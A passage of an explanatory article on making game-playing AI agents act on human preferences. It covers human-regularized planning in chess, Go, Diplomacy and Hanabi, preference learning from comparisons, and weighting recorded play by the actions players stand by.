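| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

At some settings, the program with search won over 90% of its games against the clone alone and still predicted human moves better. Search probably helps because it supplies some of the looking ahead that such clones miss. That would also explain why it helped more with the stronger chess players, who presumably look further ahead. Jacob and colleagues did not play these programs against people.

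#### The Diplomacy tournament

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) builds the same penalty into reinforcement learning. Its agent, Diplodocus, improves by playing against itself, but the human clone used in the penalty stays fixed throughout training. This keeps the agent from drifting towards conventions that work only with copies of itself.

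The simulated players also have different values of λ. A player with a high value sticks closely to human habits, and one with a low value mostly plays for the result. When Diplodocus plans a move, it models the other players as a mixture of these types but chooses its own move with a very low λ. Its moves therefore account for other players' human habits without copying all of them.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, called High and Low, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. High had stayed closer to human play during training than Low. They also entered DORA and BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against plain human clones. Each agent played 50 games, always against six people, who knew that one player was a computer but not which one.

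A player's score for a drawn game depends on the square of the number of supply centres they hold. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is about 14%. The ranking covers the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, and accounts for the strength of their opponents and their starting positions.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
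| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 6 points | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large compared with the standard errors, but the gaps between Diplodocus, BRBot and the best human players are not. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But in a separate test against a mixture of other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while BRBot scored 18%.

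Three expert players then reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

#### Partners with different skills

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and cooperate for a high score. The researchers used λ to imitate people of different skill. A plain human clone, teamed with a copy of itself, averaged 19.7 points out of 25. A model that takes λ as an input averaged 21.8 when λ was 10 and 22.7 when it was 1.

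Hu and colleagues then trained a partner for these imitated players. They again penalised it for straying from the human clone, because an unrestrained partner can learn tricks that work only because of the clone's flaws and would confuse a real person. They report that the agent outperformed human experts when each played with unfamiliar people of varied skill.

These successes depend on a score that everyone accepts. Suppose a Diplomacy player stays loyal to an ally even though betraying them would gain two supply centres. The player may value loyalty, but the method can treat it only as a habit, which it copies when λ is high and drops when λ is low. *EVE Online* has no agreed reward to put in the formula.

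### Adding judgements of behaviour

If a game has no suitable score, someone can watch an agent play and say which behaviour they prefer. In the launch-pad experiment with *Bleeding Edge*, Jelley and colleagues trained an agent in stages until it had the desired habit.

After further training on 300 chosen recordings, 100 for each pad, the broad clone succeeded in reaching a pad 89% of the time, up from 56%. A model trained on those 300 recordings alone failed about twice as often. It was also worse at getting back on course after a wrong turn, a skill the broad clone had presumably learned from players who had made one.

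Next, they trained the model that scores attempts, using comparisons decided by a fixed rule favouring one pad. When they built it on top of the clone's network, it ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly after about 100 comparisons. They estimate that a person could make that many in under an hour. Models built on random features of the images did worse, however many comparisons they were trained on. The clone's network had evidently learned to pick out things on the screen that help distinguish one attempt from another.

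In the last stage, the agent practised in the game. The higher an attempt scored, the more likely the training program made the actions the agent had taken in it. This can strengthen only behaviour that the agent already shows sometimes. An agent acting at random never reached a pad, so it would have had no successful attempts to learn from.

The same limit caused trouble with the right-hand pad. After about a day of practice, the agent reliably reached the left pad but reached the right one in only about 40% of attempts. Jelley and colleagues traced this to the 300 chosen recordings, which had made the agent more reliable but less varied, so that it hardly ever went to the right pad from the starting points on the right-hand side. The original broad clone learned to reach both pads about equally well, but its final success rate was lower. Another round of training on the agent's best-scoring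 attempts solved the problem.

A broad clone can therefore be a good starting point even if it is a poor guide to what anyone wants. This one favoured the middle pad, but that doesn't matter as long as it sometimes went to the others. The pooled clone in the three-action game trades in 32% of rounds and hunts in 28%, so a trader or a hunter who judged its play would approve of many rounds. The greedy pooled clone would be a much worse start because it only gambles.

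A rule produced the judgements in this experiment, so they were always consistent. Jelley and colleagues note that real feedback from a designer may be less consistent.

#### When human play itself counts as the preference

In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead start with an agent that has already learned to play the game well through reinforcement learning, then make it play more like a particular group of people. In their example, a cautious beginner avoids pits, a speedrunner heads straight for the finish, and an achievement hunter stops to collect stars.

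Nobody judges any behaviour in this method. The program takes a stretch of human play and a stretch of the agent's play, and counts the human one as preferred. It trains a scoring model R with the penalty

penalty = −ln σ(R(human play) − R(agent's play))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Liu and colleagues found that switching the agent straight to this new score made it forget how to play. They therefore move it gradually from the game's score to the new one, and adjust the new score to emphasise what people do and the agent doesn't yet do. On simulated walking robots and Atari games, the method matched the chosen human style better than other ways of continuing the agent's training in 17 of 21 tasks.

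This works well if the aim is an opponent that plays like a beginner. But it can't distinguish what people prefer from what they do. Suppose an agent in the three-action game has learned to trade in nearly every round, and a developer wants to align it with the traders. The most obvious difference between the agent and the traders is that the traders gamble in 40% of rounds. The scoring model would therefore rate gambling above trading, and the adjustment would train the agent to gamble more, even though gambling is the habit the traders would like to lose.

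### Asking players what they stand by

None of these methods asks players which of their own actions they would stand by. A developer could do this by replaying parts of a game to the person who played it. If eᵢ(a | s) is the share of times that player i stands by action a in situation s, the developer can give each recorded action that weight in training. The clone then approaches

π(a | s) ∝ πᵢ(a | s) · eᵢ(a | s)

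Suppose players in the three-action game are asked only about their gambles, and they disown every one. The table shows an agent's value per round to a trader and to a hunter, depending on what the developer has added to the recordings.

| Added to the recordings | Trader, sampling | Hunter, sampling | Trader, most common action | Hunter, most common action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
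| Who played | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Which actions players disown | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

With both additions, each player's clone does the activity that player wants in 50 of every 60 remaining rounds, or 83%. In the other 17%, traders hunt and hunters trade, and players might disown those rounds too if the developer asked.

Knowing who played is enough for a greedy clone only while the bias is fairly weak. Suppose each player gambled in 50% of rounds and did the activity they wanted in 40%. A greedy clone of each player would always gamble and earn a reward of 0. If the gambles that players disowned were removed from the data, the greedy clone would earn 1, and a clone that samples its actions would earn 0.8.

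This assumes that players judge their own actions well. Suppose half of all gambles pay off, and players disown only the ones they lost. Gambles still make up a quarter of the remaining rounds, and a clone that samples earns about 0.63. Players may also miss their own mistakes. A chess beginner will probably stand by a pawn push that loses a rook until someone shows them the queen's reply, so the developer has to decide what information to show with the replay.

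Asking the same question again a week later would give some idea of how reliable the answers are. If players give the same answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each answer is wrong about 11% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). Repeating the question can reveal careless errors but not a consistent bias, because a player who always excuses a winning gamble will do so both times.

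Players who change their answers are not always being careless. The late-night player may sincerely give one answer at midnight and another at breakfast, and a developer would need one of the accounts of considered preference to choose between them.

Nobody will review every button press of an evening's play, so a developer would have to ask about a small sample and train a model to predict the other answers. The launch-pad experiment used 100 comparisons, which suggests that this could take little effort for a simple choice, though probably not for a whole style of play. The developer could also use the answers to train a model of people's biases.

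Finally, removing the actions a player disowns leaves something to copy only if the player sometimes did something else. If the late-night player has started another game at every opportunity and disowns all those choices, the recordings contain no example of stopping. The developer would have to ask what the player would rather have done, and rely on an answer the player has never acted on.
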